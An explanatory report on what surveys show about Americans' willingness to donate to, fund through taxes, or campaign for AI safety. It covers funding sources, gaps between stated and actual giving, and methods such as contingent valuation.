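# Public willingness to donate to, fund and campaign for AI safety: what surveys measure and what people do

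## What does willingness to support AI safety mean, and how can words and deeds differ?

Public willingness to support AI safety is the readiness of ordinary people to give up something, usually money or time, to reduce the harm artificial intelligence does. Researchers mostly study it by asking samples of adults about donations, taxes, petitions and protests. Much less often, they track what the same adults go on to do. Stated willingness, meaning what people say they would give or do when their answer doesn't commit them to anything, can be much greater than what they then give or do.

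Many Americans worry about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, had already reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development but not stop it. Concern was similarly common in February, when Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the "too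 quickly" share at 63%. However, none of these questions tested whether respondents would give up money or anything else to act on their concern.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Worry like this can be sincere and still never lead to a donation or a call to Congress.

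### Who pays for AI safety now

AI safety research is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as making models more reliable or working out what happens inside them, and the rest deals with rules and oversight, such as independent audits of AI companies. Many people in the field care most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

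Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field back to a small group of private donors and a few research groups, including the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They call the field an elite-led project. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare framed their causes early as social problems, while AI risk began as a technical issue that few people had heard of. The field therefore probably had little practical reason to find out whether the public would pay for its work.

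Companies, governments, large philanthropies and small donors all fund the work today, in very unequal amounts. AI companies employ safety teams, whose total cost is hard for outsiders to estimate, and some also support outside researchers. In October 2026, for example, the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from Manifund, a platform that channels money to safety projects. Governments and companies often fund work together. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million, counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers. In the United States, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly offer universities awards of about $1.5 million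 each.

The best figures concern philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund uses a slightly broader definition and puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million. Its best guesses for all the philanthropies in its main table add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and the 2026 sum includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November had not published a list of its AI grants.

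So one organisation supplied about 70% of the 2025 total, and the list is less varied than it looks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn is to pay $34 million of that and Moskovitz, again, $29 million. Some of the same funders support the research non-profit FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters behind its commitments for 2025.

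Small donors give little compared with these sums. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that 2,171 people gave $1.5 million in 2025 to the Emerging Challenges Fund, a public fund for AI and other catastrophic risks. That is about $690 each, and less than 0.4% of what Coefficient Giving alone spent. Longview, whose main business is advising wealthy donors, is now closing the fund, according to Manifund. The big funders look for wealthy partners. Coefficient Giving wants people who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview's private funds start at $100,000. Someone with $50 can give through Manifund's site or the Transformative AI Fund. Few people outside the field will have heard of either, and the low number of small donors may partly reflect how seldom people are asked to give.

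A much larger sum may come from the AI companies themselves. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, offers a modelled estimate of about $40 billion a year in extra American giving, across all causes, if both listings go ahead.

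The public's $50 gifts may still matter. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that if the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies rises and falls with the value of those companies, the scrutiny is less independent than it looks. Small donors have no such tie, so their gifts might be worth something even when the total is modest. A long list of contributors also shows politicians that many people support the cause, which one large cheque does not.

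### From worry to a bank transfer

Between a worried answer and a payment lie several steps, and most published polls stop at the early ones.

Support for AI safety starts with concern about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 38% were very concerned, so almost half of the 73% were only somewhat concerned. People also worry about different things. When asked to choose, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers mattered to about as many people as keeping AI under human control. Someone who mainly worries about unemployment may not want to fund research on the inner workings of language models,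 even if they report high concern about AI in general.

Policy support comes next, where respondents say what somebody else should do. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That last phrase adds a drawback, which makes the question harder than most, but the drawback falls on nobody in particular. Fewer people agree when a question offers a reasonable alternative. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% favoured strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The two polls give quite different impressions of public opinion, but their samples and timing also differ, so the drop from 86% can't be attributed to wording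 alone.

Intention questions ask respondents what they would do themselves, such as "Would you donate to an organisation that works on AI safety?" or "Would you join a protest?" Some surveys ask for an amount to try to measure willingness to pay, which is the most a person would give up to obtain something, such as a lower risk of disaster. Economists call this survey method contingent valuation when the thing has no market price. Respondents don't actually pay anything when they answer either kind of question.

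Signing a petition or sending a ready-made letter to a senator is a real act, but an easy one. A more demanding act takes a sum of money that the person notices, an evening, or a weekend on the street. Researchers can include acts in a questionnaire by using an incentivised measure, a question whose answer moves real money or triggers a real act. For example, they might give each respondent a $2 bonus and let the respondent donate any part of it to a charity. This choice is a deed, but giving away a $2 windfall is easier than giving away $2 one already had, and much easier than donating by monthly direct debit.

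People need not take these steps in order. Someone may sponsor a friend's fundraising run without thinking about AI. Words and deeds conflict only when people have said what they themselves do or would do. AP-NORC asked what the *government* should do, so a person who supports strict regulation but gives nothing is not necessarily failing to act on a belief. They may think the state should control AI, vote accordingly, and regard private donations as the wrong tool.

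### Three gaps between words and deeds

Psychologists use "attitude-behaviour gap" for any mismatch between what people think or say they will do and what they do. The term covers at least three kinds of mismatch, and a survey can be affected by one without the others.

The *level gap* is a sample's average *s* minus its average *b*, where *s* is what a person states and *b* is what that person does. Both are measured in dollars, or both as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If 30% of a sample say they will donate and 2% do, the level gap is 28 percentage points. Some researchers prefer the ratio, which here is 15 to 1. Economists use the term hypothetical bias when people overstate what they would pay because the payment is imaginary.

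The *prediction gap* is how far people's answers fail to predict what those same people will do. One simple measure is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between *s* and *b*. The correlation is 1 when people who state more give more in exact proportion, and 0 when stated amounts have no linear relationship with giving. To calculate it, a researcher needs both survey answers and donation records for the same people, so comparing a national poll with a charity's accounts can reveal a level gap but not a prediction gap.

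An invented example with ten people shows how much what people say they will give can differ from what they do give. Each person answers two differently worded surveys about a donation and later gives the amount in the second column.

| Person | Really gave | Stated in survey A | Stated in survey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $40 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| 3 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
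| 5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 6 | $10 | $20 | $50 |
| 7 | $10 | $0 | $50 |
| 8 | $20 | $0 | $100 |
| 9 | $20 | $0 | $100 |
| 10 | $40 | $20 | $200 |
| **Average** | **$10** | **$10** | **$50** |

In Survey A, the average promised gift equals the average actual gift, but the correlation between what each person promised and gave is 0. The person who promised most gave nothing, and three of the five givers had promised nothing. In Survey B, the average promise is five times the average gift, but the correlation is 1, and dividing each person's answer by five gives their exact gift. In both surveys, five out of ten people said they would give and five did, so comparing only the *share* of donors would show no level gap in either.

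The two gaps are more closely linked when answers are yes or no. If 60 people in 100 say they will donate and only 10 do, at least 50 of the 60 did not do what they said. The question may still help predict who donates, because all 10 donors may be among those who said yes.

The *effect gap* is the difference between a message's effect on what people say (Δ*s*) and its effect on what they do (Δ*b*), or Δ*s* − Δ*b*. To measure it, researchers show the message, perhaps a video about AI risk, to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then compare the two groups. Suppose 40% of those who saw the video say they would donate, against 30% of the others, while 3% of each group gives. The video raised intentions by ten points and didn't change behaviour, so the effect gap is ten points. If another video raises intentions from 30% to 33% and real donations from 2% to 5%, the effect gap is zero,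 although the level gap is 28 points in both groups. When researchers measure the effect on an attitude, such as worry on a seven-point scale, the two effects have different units, and researchers have to convert them to a common scale before subtracting.

### What the gaps mean for people who use polls

A fundraiser who relied on survey A would set a sound budget but write to the wrong people, while one who relied on survey B would write to the right people but set a budget five times too large. Fundraisers have to do both jobs, so they need to know which error a survey tends to make, and they can't learn this from a single figure for the gap between what people say and what they do.

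Campaigners face the effect gap whenever they test messages. They usually show several versions to an online panel and keep the one that most raises concern or intention to act. This works if the same version also leads to the most action. About two-thirds of Americans already say that AI is moving too fast, which is another reason to doubt that campaigners should aim to raise concern. The harder task may be mobilisation, which means getting people to act on a view they already hold, and a message that changes minds can be poor at mobilising people.

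A poll on policy support may give legislators the information they want even if nobody in the sample would donate. But it doesn't show whether voters care enough to reward or punish politicians over the issue. The AP-NORC poll gives some reason to doubt that they do, because about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, which leaves many concerned people with no obvious party to vote for. Political money, meanwhile, moved towards safety in the autumn of 2026. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe a political committee that started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation and then reported no new donations for the quarter before the midterm elections, while committees in favour of AI safety became a major funding force. They link its troubles to voters' support for regulation. They may well be right, but a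 few rich donors can fund such committees, so the accounts would look much the same whether or not the worried majority had begun to donate.

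## How many people say they would donate to AI safety or campaign for it?

Nobody has a good estimate yet. No survey of a representative sample seems to have asked adults whether they intend to give their own money to AI safety by a given date, and how much. Researchers have asked Americans two easier questions, whether they approve of other people giving money to reduce AI risk and whether they would consider giving some themselves. There is slightly more evidence on campaigning, but much of it concerns civic action in general or campaigns to protect AI systems from people.

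### Approving of other people's donations

The largest set of answers comes from *Pulse*, a recurring survey of American attitudes to charity by Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and funders. The first wave surveyed 4,890 US adults from July to September 2024. It covered ten causes, including cancer research, civil rights and farmed animal welfare, and listed AI risk and existential risk separately.

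Six in ten respondents said how far they "support or oppose charitable donors giving money to" each cause. The other four in ten rated each cause's importance, after an introduction that mentioned "the most important issues to be tackled in the world". The researchers split the sample because people can think a problem important without seeing it as a job for charity. Nuclear weapons, for example, came in the top four on importance but last on support for donations. Rethink Priorities suspects that people see little chance of a donation preventing a nuclear war.

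AI risk did poorly on both questions, so it was less of an anomaly. It fell in the bottom half on importance, along with existential risk, pandemic preparedness and farmed animal welfare, which came last. On donations, AI risk came slightly below farmed animal welfare. Cancer research and mental health led both lists.

Respondents rated nearly every cause much closer to "extremely important" than to "not at all important", so a low rank didn't mean hostility. But donors have limited money, and AI risk competes for it with causes that people rate higher. Rethink Priorities estimates that 69% of adults would support donations to cancer research more strongly than donations to global health, and global health itself tended to rate above AI risk. AI risk has one advantage over climate change, which is that Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on it. Democrats gave climate change an average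 importance of 8.7 out of 10, while Republicans gave it 5.8.

Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse* surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025. This time they were split almost evenly, with 2,773 rating importance and 2,835 rating donations. Neither set of ratings changed reliably for any cause, although a new president had taken office and cut foreign aid since the first wave. The second wave also asked people how their own donation plans had changed since those cuts, but that question wasn't about AI. Both waves took place before the 2026 polls, so they can't show whether that year's events made AI charities more popular.

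To make the results match the population, Rethink Priorities set quotas for the sample and then used multilevel regression and poststratification. The regression estimates how answers vary with age, sex, household income, education, racial identity, party, region and state. Where a group has few respondents, the model pulls its estimate towards the overall pattern. Poststratification then weights each group by its true size, so the national estimate is Σ*Nⱼ*θ*ⱼ* / Σ*Nⱼ*, where θ*ⱼ* is the estimated average answer in group *j* and *Nⱼ* is the number of US adults in that group. Suppose graduates rate a cause 8 and everyone else rates it 6. If graduates make up half the sample but only 35% of the population, the raw average is 7.0 and the corrected one is 6.7.

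Weighting a sample to match the census corrects only for the traits used in the weighting. People who sign up to answer surveys may be unusual in ways the census doesn't record, and a comparison of two samples suggests that this can skew estimates of support for activism. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) put the same questions to 1,099 Americans from Ipsos and other panels and to 1,510 from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After weighting, the two samples still differed significantly on 82% of the items. Prolific's respondents were less favourable to activism on behalf of sentient AIs, by about a quarter of a point on the agreement scale. Demographics couldn't explain this, because the traits the researchers measured predicted that the Prolific sample would be more favourable.

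A bigger problem, which even a perfect sample would not fix, is that people can sincerely approve of donors without ever giving to charity themselves. In the first wave of *Pulse*, an estimated 54% of adults said they had given to any charity in the past year. Many of those who approve of donations to AI charities must therefore, by their own account, not have given to any charity recently.

People seem less likely to agree as a question gets closer to asking for their own money. Rethink Priorities asked half the first-wave sample whether it was "both possible and morally good for most people in the United States" to give 10% of their income to charities that help people in poor countries. More people disagreed than agreed, and over three times as many strongly disagreed as strongly agreed. Because the question was about a large share of income and a different cause, we can't use the answers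 to predict whether people would give $20 to an AI safety group. They do show that people who support charity in general can balk at a specific sacrifice.

Questions about public money raise the same difficulty, because the money is mostly other people's. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought that preventing human extinction deserved far more of society's resources, though they didn't put it above every other issue.

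In *Pulse*, Rethink Priorities reports a tight link across ten causes between average ratings of importance and average support for donations, with nuclear weapons as the exception. Different people answered the two questions, so the data can't show whether the individuals who think AI risk is important are also the ones who want donors to fund work on it.

### Considering a donation of one's own

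One survey did ask people about their own money. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies how people regard AIs and other non-human minds, added a one-off survey on AI safety to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) series. It ran from May to July 2023 with a sample of 1,099 US adults, weighted to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*).

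Respondents rated how far they agreed with a series of statements. One was that they "would consider donating to an organization" that was "working to reduce risks of human extinction from AI". In their discussion, the researchers wrote that people "would consider personally donating" to such organisations. This is encouraging for fundraisers and about as close as survey research on AI safety has come to measuring personal giving, but it falls far short of a forecast of donations.

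Much of the gap between agreeing with the statement and donating comes from the word "consider", because a person who thinks about a donation for ten seconds and decides against it has considered donating. The statement also mentions no amount, date or particular charity, so respondents could imagine a small gift to an excellent organisation at a convenient time.

The scoring adds to the problem, because Pauketat and colleagues counted "somewhat agree", "agree" and "strongly agree" all as agreement and left out everyone who had no opinion. Leaving those people out makes little difference on familiar topics, but it could matter a good deal on AI charities, which most people have never come across. If 30% of a sample had no opinion and half of the rest agreed, the published figure would be 50%, although only 35% of the whole sample had agreed.

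Respondents also saw the donation statement partway through a long questionnaire about AI. It appeared in random order among other statements, including that AI would probably wipe out humanity and that AI safety is one of the world's most pressing issues. Few people who get a fundraising email have just spent several minutes thinking about human extinction. These problems matter more than the sampling error, which is about three percentage points either way for a sample of this size.

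Concern about AI may have grown or changed since 2023, but the survey was run only once, so there is no later figure to compare. The second wave of Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* survey suggests that concern was shallow two years later. It found solid average agreement (1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3) with a statement that AI poses significant danger, but 37% of adults worried about AI's impact "only a little bit" in daily life and another 19% not at all. People who rarely think about a danger are unlikely to donate regularly, even if they would agree to consider it.

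### Campaigns, petitions and protests

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that, in the same 2023 survey, 71.3% of respondents with an opinion agreed with the statement "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development." The statement is about campaigns that others run.

The survey didn't ask whether respondents would take part in such a campaign, but it did ask about both support and participation on a related subject, the treatment of AIs themselves. While 53.0% supported campaigns against the exploitation of AIs, only 29.3% agreed that they "would consider joining a public demonstration" against their mistreatment.

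If support for slowing AI shrank in the same proportion, about 39% of people with an opinion would consider joining a demonstration for that. This is a rough guess, and the drop might be smaller because many people find the mistreatment of AIs an odd thing to protest about, while job losses or human extinction threaten the protesters themselves. But 39% of American adults is around 100 million people, and nobody expects a march of that size. Many people who would consider joining a demonstration might not go.

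The Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI risk, ran a larger survey in June 2025, with about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use it to examine who might be mobilised. Most respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60%) and on jobs (57%), and only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. More people thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind (42%) than thought that they did (33%). Yet respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, so people with time for politics may spend it on other issues.

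Averages can hide a small group that is ready to act, so Seismic looked for one. Respondents placed themselves on fifteen sliders between opposite statements. The analysts reduced the overlapping answers to fewer dimensions using principal component analysis. They then fitted a model that estimates each respondent's probability of belonging to each of twenty clusters, and assigned everyone to their most likely cluster. Five clusters stood out for their members' concern about AI or the exposure of their jobs to it, and for a greater tendency to take civic action.

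One of the five is the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, or roughly one adult in 25. They use AI eagerly and trust it more than most people do, but are also very worried about its risks. They join protests and other civic actions much more often than the average person in their country. This makes them promising recruits for a campaign, and even a few per cent of them would make a large movement.

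There are two reasons for caution. Seismic chose these clusters partly because their members were more active, so their activity is partly a result of that choice. The activity is also not specific to AI. Someone who has marched about rent or the climate is more likely to march about AI than someone who has never marched, but they haven't said that they would. Seismic's later message test, in which Americans chose the most and least compelling of several messages, ranks the messages but doesn't measure what share of people are willing to act.

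The 2026 polls by AP-NORC, Quinnipiac and Pew mainly report how worried people are about AI and their views on policy. There seems to be no representative figure for how many people say they would sign a petition, write to a lawmaker or volunteer over AI. This is odd, because these questions are cheap to ask and the AI safety field spends a good deal on influencing public opinion.

### What different questions inflate

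The results of any future survey that fills these gaps could easily differ severalfold depending on the form of question. The wordings in this table are illustrations.

| Form of question | Example | What it tends to inflate |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | "I would donate to an AI safety charity." | The number of willing people, since agreeing is easy and polite |
| Likelihood scale | "How likely are you to donate in the next year?" | The number of donors, if analysts count "somewhat likely" as a yes |
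| Open amount | "How much would you give?" | The average gift, since a few huge answers pull it up |
| Dividing a fixed sum | "How would you split $100 among these ten causes?" | The total given, since the question supplies the money |

The AIMS survey gives a rough check on agree/disagree questions, because it included statements both for and against one policy. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, while 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. These add up to 108%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 8% agreed with both statements. This changes the overall picture only modestly, since up to 63% still did not oppose regulation when the wording was reversed. Wording might affect answers to the donation statement more, because fewer people have a settled view on donating, but the survey did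 not include a reversed version of it.

Small errors of this kind matter most when the true number is small. Rethink Priorities asked people which terms they had heard of and included an invented one, "Globally Neutral Advocacy". About 8% claimed to have heard of it. About 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, but only 1% to 2% could explain roughly what it was. If 2% of adults truly intend to give to AI safety and another 8% say yes for no particular reason, the survey shows 10%, and four in five of the apparent donors have no real intention of giving. A few careless answers distort the results much less on questions about regulation, which most people really do favour.

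Likelihood scales are an improvement because they let people express doubt. But they are still prone to what Trippenbach and colleagues call "top-box inflation", where answers crowd at the top of the scale and make it hard to tell one item from another. The labels are also vague. If 100 people tick "somewhat likely" and each has a one in ten chance of giving, about ten will give, so an analyst who counts all 100 as future donors overestimates tenfold. Asking for a percentage chance would give a much closer estimate, provided that people know their own chances.

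When a survey lets people write in any amount, the result can depend on whether the average is a mean or a median. If 95 people out of 100 write $0 and five write $1,000, the mean is $50 and the median is $0. A headline about the "average American" could use either number. The five large answers might come from people who would give that much or from people who named a generous figure without meaning to give it, and readers can't tell which from the survey alone.

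Asking people to divide a fixed sum is useful because every dollar for AI safety has to come from something else. The *Pulse* ratings lacked this constraint, and respondents rated almost everything highly. However, people may be dividing money they never meant to give away. A result such as "8% to AI safety" describes their priorities among causes. To estimate donations, fundraisers would have to multiply it by the amount people give, which for many is zero.

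A list of causes also reminds people of things they wouldn't have thought of. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities asked about 1,500 British adults to name likely causes of human extinction in their own words, and 9% named AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, had found about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands. In the AIMS survey a year earlier, 48% of Americans with an opinion had agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The questions and dates differ, so the gap between 48% and 7% doesn't measure the effect of prompting precisely, but it is too large to ignore. More people will support AI safety when a question names it as a possible use for their money than would have thought of it unprompted.

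## Would people pay for AI safety through taxes, prices, investments or slower progress?

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development in return for safety rules. Nobody has established how much of a slowdown they would accept or how much money they would give up, because pollsters tend to ask about these without specifying an amount.

People can support AI safety without donating. Governments can fund the work from taxes, companies can spend more on it and raise their prices, and investors can accept lower returns from safer firms. Everyone can also wait longer for whatever benefits AI would bring. Taxes avoid the free-rider problem that donations have. Someone who gives $50 barely changes a risk that the whole world shares, and would get the same protection if others gave and they didn't. A tax makes everybody pay, so a person could sensibly refuse to donate $50 and still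 vote for a tax that costs them $500.

### Taxes and public budgets

The closest evidence on public spending is about human extinction in general. In one survey in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 183 Americans rated how important it was to fund extinction prevention compared with areas of government such as education, health care and social security. Their average answer was 5.43 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint and 7 meant that funding extinction prevention was much more important. This result is surprisingly strong, but the sample was small and respondents did not have to cut any other spending. Coleman and colleagues found less urgency. Their median American respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and respondents thought it would have to be around 30% for prevention to become the very highest priority.

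In a poll of 2,052 adults for Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025), more than half backed each government policy on a list "even if they may slow business innovation or increase cost". The list included taxes on AI use and on profits from AI. But those taxes would fall first on companies and heavy users, and the revenue need not go to safety. There seems to be no representative figure for how many people would pay higher taxes themselves to fund AI safety research.

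### Dearer products and lower returns

The phrase "or increase cost" is also about as close as these polls come to covering higher prices, and it doesn't specify whose costs would rise. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) shows why it matters who pays. Of 1,000 adults, 59% said that companies should spend more than 5% of their AI budgets, excluding infrastructure, on safety, and 57% put lower prices for customers among their top three uses for the gains from AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% gave both answers. The survey didn't make respondents choose between the two, although a company that spends more on safety has less left for price cuts.

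A pollster could easily ask people whether they would pay $23 a month instead of $20 for an AI assistant that had passed an independent safety test, but there seem to be no results from questions like this.

The 59% is hard to interpret partly because respondents couldn't know whether 5% would be an increase. Just Capital (2025) had found that the top AI developers and users did not publicly disclose their safety spending. The 2026 sample also left out the roughly one in five adults who neither used AI nor were interested in it.

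Investors gave similar answers. In the 2026 survey, 56% of roughly 100 institutional investors wanted more than 5% to go to safety, while 54% of corporate leaders thought up to 5% was appropriate. With so few investors, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten points, so the true share could be below half. The investors were fund managers and analysts, who mostly handle other people's savings. They may also think safety spending protects profits, since an accident can ruin a company, in which case they would be giving up nothing.

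An investor pays for safety only by accepting a lower return. Someone who moves $10,000 from a fund that returns 7% to a safety-focused fund that returns 6% gives up $100 a year. Buying shares in an AI-testing start-up because you expect it to grow involves no such sacrifice, even if the start-up's work is useful. Just Capital's questions were about how companies should spend, and there seems to be no good survey evidence on how many ordinary savers would give up $100 a year in this way.

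### Waiting longer for AI's benefits

Pollsters have asked far more about slower progress, most recently in the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026. That poll surveyed 1,202 adults, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Gallup found much the same in 2025, as Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* covers a similar question from the 2025 Axios Harris poll. The quotations in the table come from the pollsters' published results.

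| Poll | What respondents could favour | Cost named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Requiring AI developers "to meet independent safety standards" | "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Government keeping its rules on data security and AI safety | "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" | 80% |
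| Same question, other option | Government putting the fastest AI development first | "even if it means reducing rules for AI safety and data security" | 9%, with 11% unsure |
| Axios Harris, 2025 (The Daily Beast) | Businesses getting AI right | Slower progress | 77%, against 23% for speed |

Gallup's version is fairer than a simple support-or-oppose question because both options have a drawback. But it combines AI safety with data security, so a person who mainly wants companies to protect their bank details would choose the same option as a person who fears extinction. That option had support across party lines, from 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents.

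Many people recognise that AI rules could slow progress. In *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, 1,202 adults read arguments against specific AI rules before giving a view. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against one set of rules convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. The university nevertheless reports that the public is more wary of unconstrained AI than of regulation.

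Even so, a question that doesn't say how long the delay would be is a weak test, because someone who would accept three months but not ten years can honestly say yes. Support seems to fall as the slowdown gets larger. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found nearly three-quarters in favour of slow, heavily regulated development, but just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove safety. When Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for the pace of AI, 47% wanted to slow down and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Some of the 47% might also have accepted a stop, so 30% probably underestimates support for one.

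A bigger problem is that many respondents may not see slower AI as a sacrifice. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, would gain from a delay, so support from people like him isn't evidence that they would give something up. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on 3,152 adults, reports that optimism about AI's effects on the economy, productivity and jobs has declined since 2025. Support for slowing down could therefore rise simply because people expect to miss out on fewer benefits.

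People can also support a slowdown without accepting its consequences. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% of respondents thought it was important to stay ahead of China in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 55% wanted to keep that lead and supported standards that might slow American companies, but nobody asked them which they would give up.

### How economists would put a price on AI safety

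Climate polling has gone further by asking about a specific amount. Fortune (2024) covers an international survey on whether people would give up 1% of their pay to fight climate change. Most people worldwide were willing, but most in the United States, Britain and Canada were not. The 1% question covers only one amount, so it can't show whether those who refused would have given half as much.

In contingent valuation, researchers solve this by offering different prices to different people. Suppose they wanted to value a national institute that tests powerful AI models before release.

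They would first describe what the institute would do and how much it would lower the risk of a catastrophe. Then they would name the means of payment, perhaps an annual tax on every household. A tax is better than a donation here because respondents can't hope that others will pay for them. *Conservation or deterioration in heritage sites (2019)* explains that economists favour referendum-style questions partly because such questions reduce free-riding.

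Next, each respondent would see one randomly chosen price and vote yes or no. This is easier than naming an amount, and it resembles a real ballot. Random assignment should make the groups shown different prices alike in other ways, so differences in their answers should come from the price.

Finally, the researchers would estimate willingness to pay from the share of people who accept each price. In this invented example, each of four groups of 200 people votes on a different annual tax.

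| Annual tax | Share voting yes | Share who would pay this much but not the next price | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 60% | 10% | $2 |
| $50 | 50% | 20% | $10 |
| $100 | 30% | 20% | $20 |
| $200 | 10% | 10% | $20 |
| **Total** | | **60%** | **$52** |

Half the sample would accept $50, so the median is $50. To get a cautious mean, the researchers count each person at the highest price they are known to accept. For instance, 50% accept $50 and 30% accept $100, so the 20% whose limit is between the two count as $50. The 40% who refuse $20 count as zero. The mean is then at least $52 per household, or about $6.8 billion a year for 130 million American households.

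The mean depends on how much the people who accept the top price of $200 would pay. If that 10% would pay $1,000 on average, the mean rises from $52 to $132 with the same votes. All these votes are also hypothetical, so the totals may be too high.

Economists have used the method for goods almost as remote from daily life as AI safety research. *Willingness to pay for basic research (2016)* applies it to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures (2016)* uses the example of an imaginary institute that looks for planets outside the solar system. Its costs exceed its practical benefits by €40 million, or €8 for each of the country's 5 million taxpayers. The institute is therefore worth building if the average taxpayer values its discoveries at more than €8, which researchers could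 check with a survey of 600 people.

There seems to be no published study of this kind on AI risk or human extinction. The Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World* describes a project on how the public sees catastrophic risks, including AI. Part of the project covers the trade-offs people would accept between addressing these risks and addressing other global problems.

The hardest step for AI would be describing what respondents would be paying for, because experts can't say how much a testing institute would lower the risk. A respondent who thinks the institute would achieve nothing will vote no at any price, even if they care a great deal about AI safety, so researchers would have to ask people why they voted no.

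A choice experiment might be more useful for comparing money with delay, because it could put a dollar value on the "slower" progress described in the polls. Respondents choose repeatedly between packages that differ in several ways. For example, one plan might cost $40 a year and delay new AI models by six months, while another costs $10 a year and delays them by two years. If people are on average indifferent between those two, they value avoiding the extra 18 months of delay at $30 a year.

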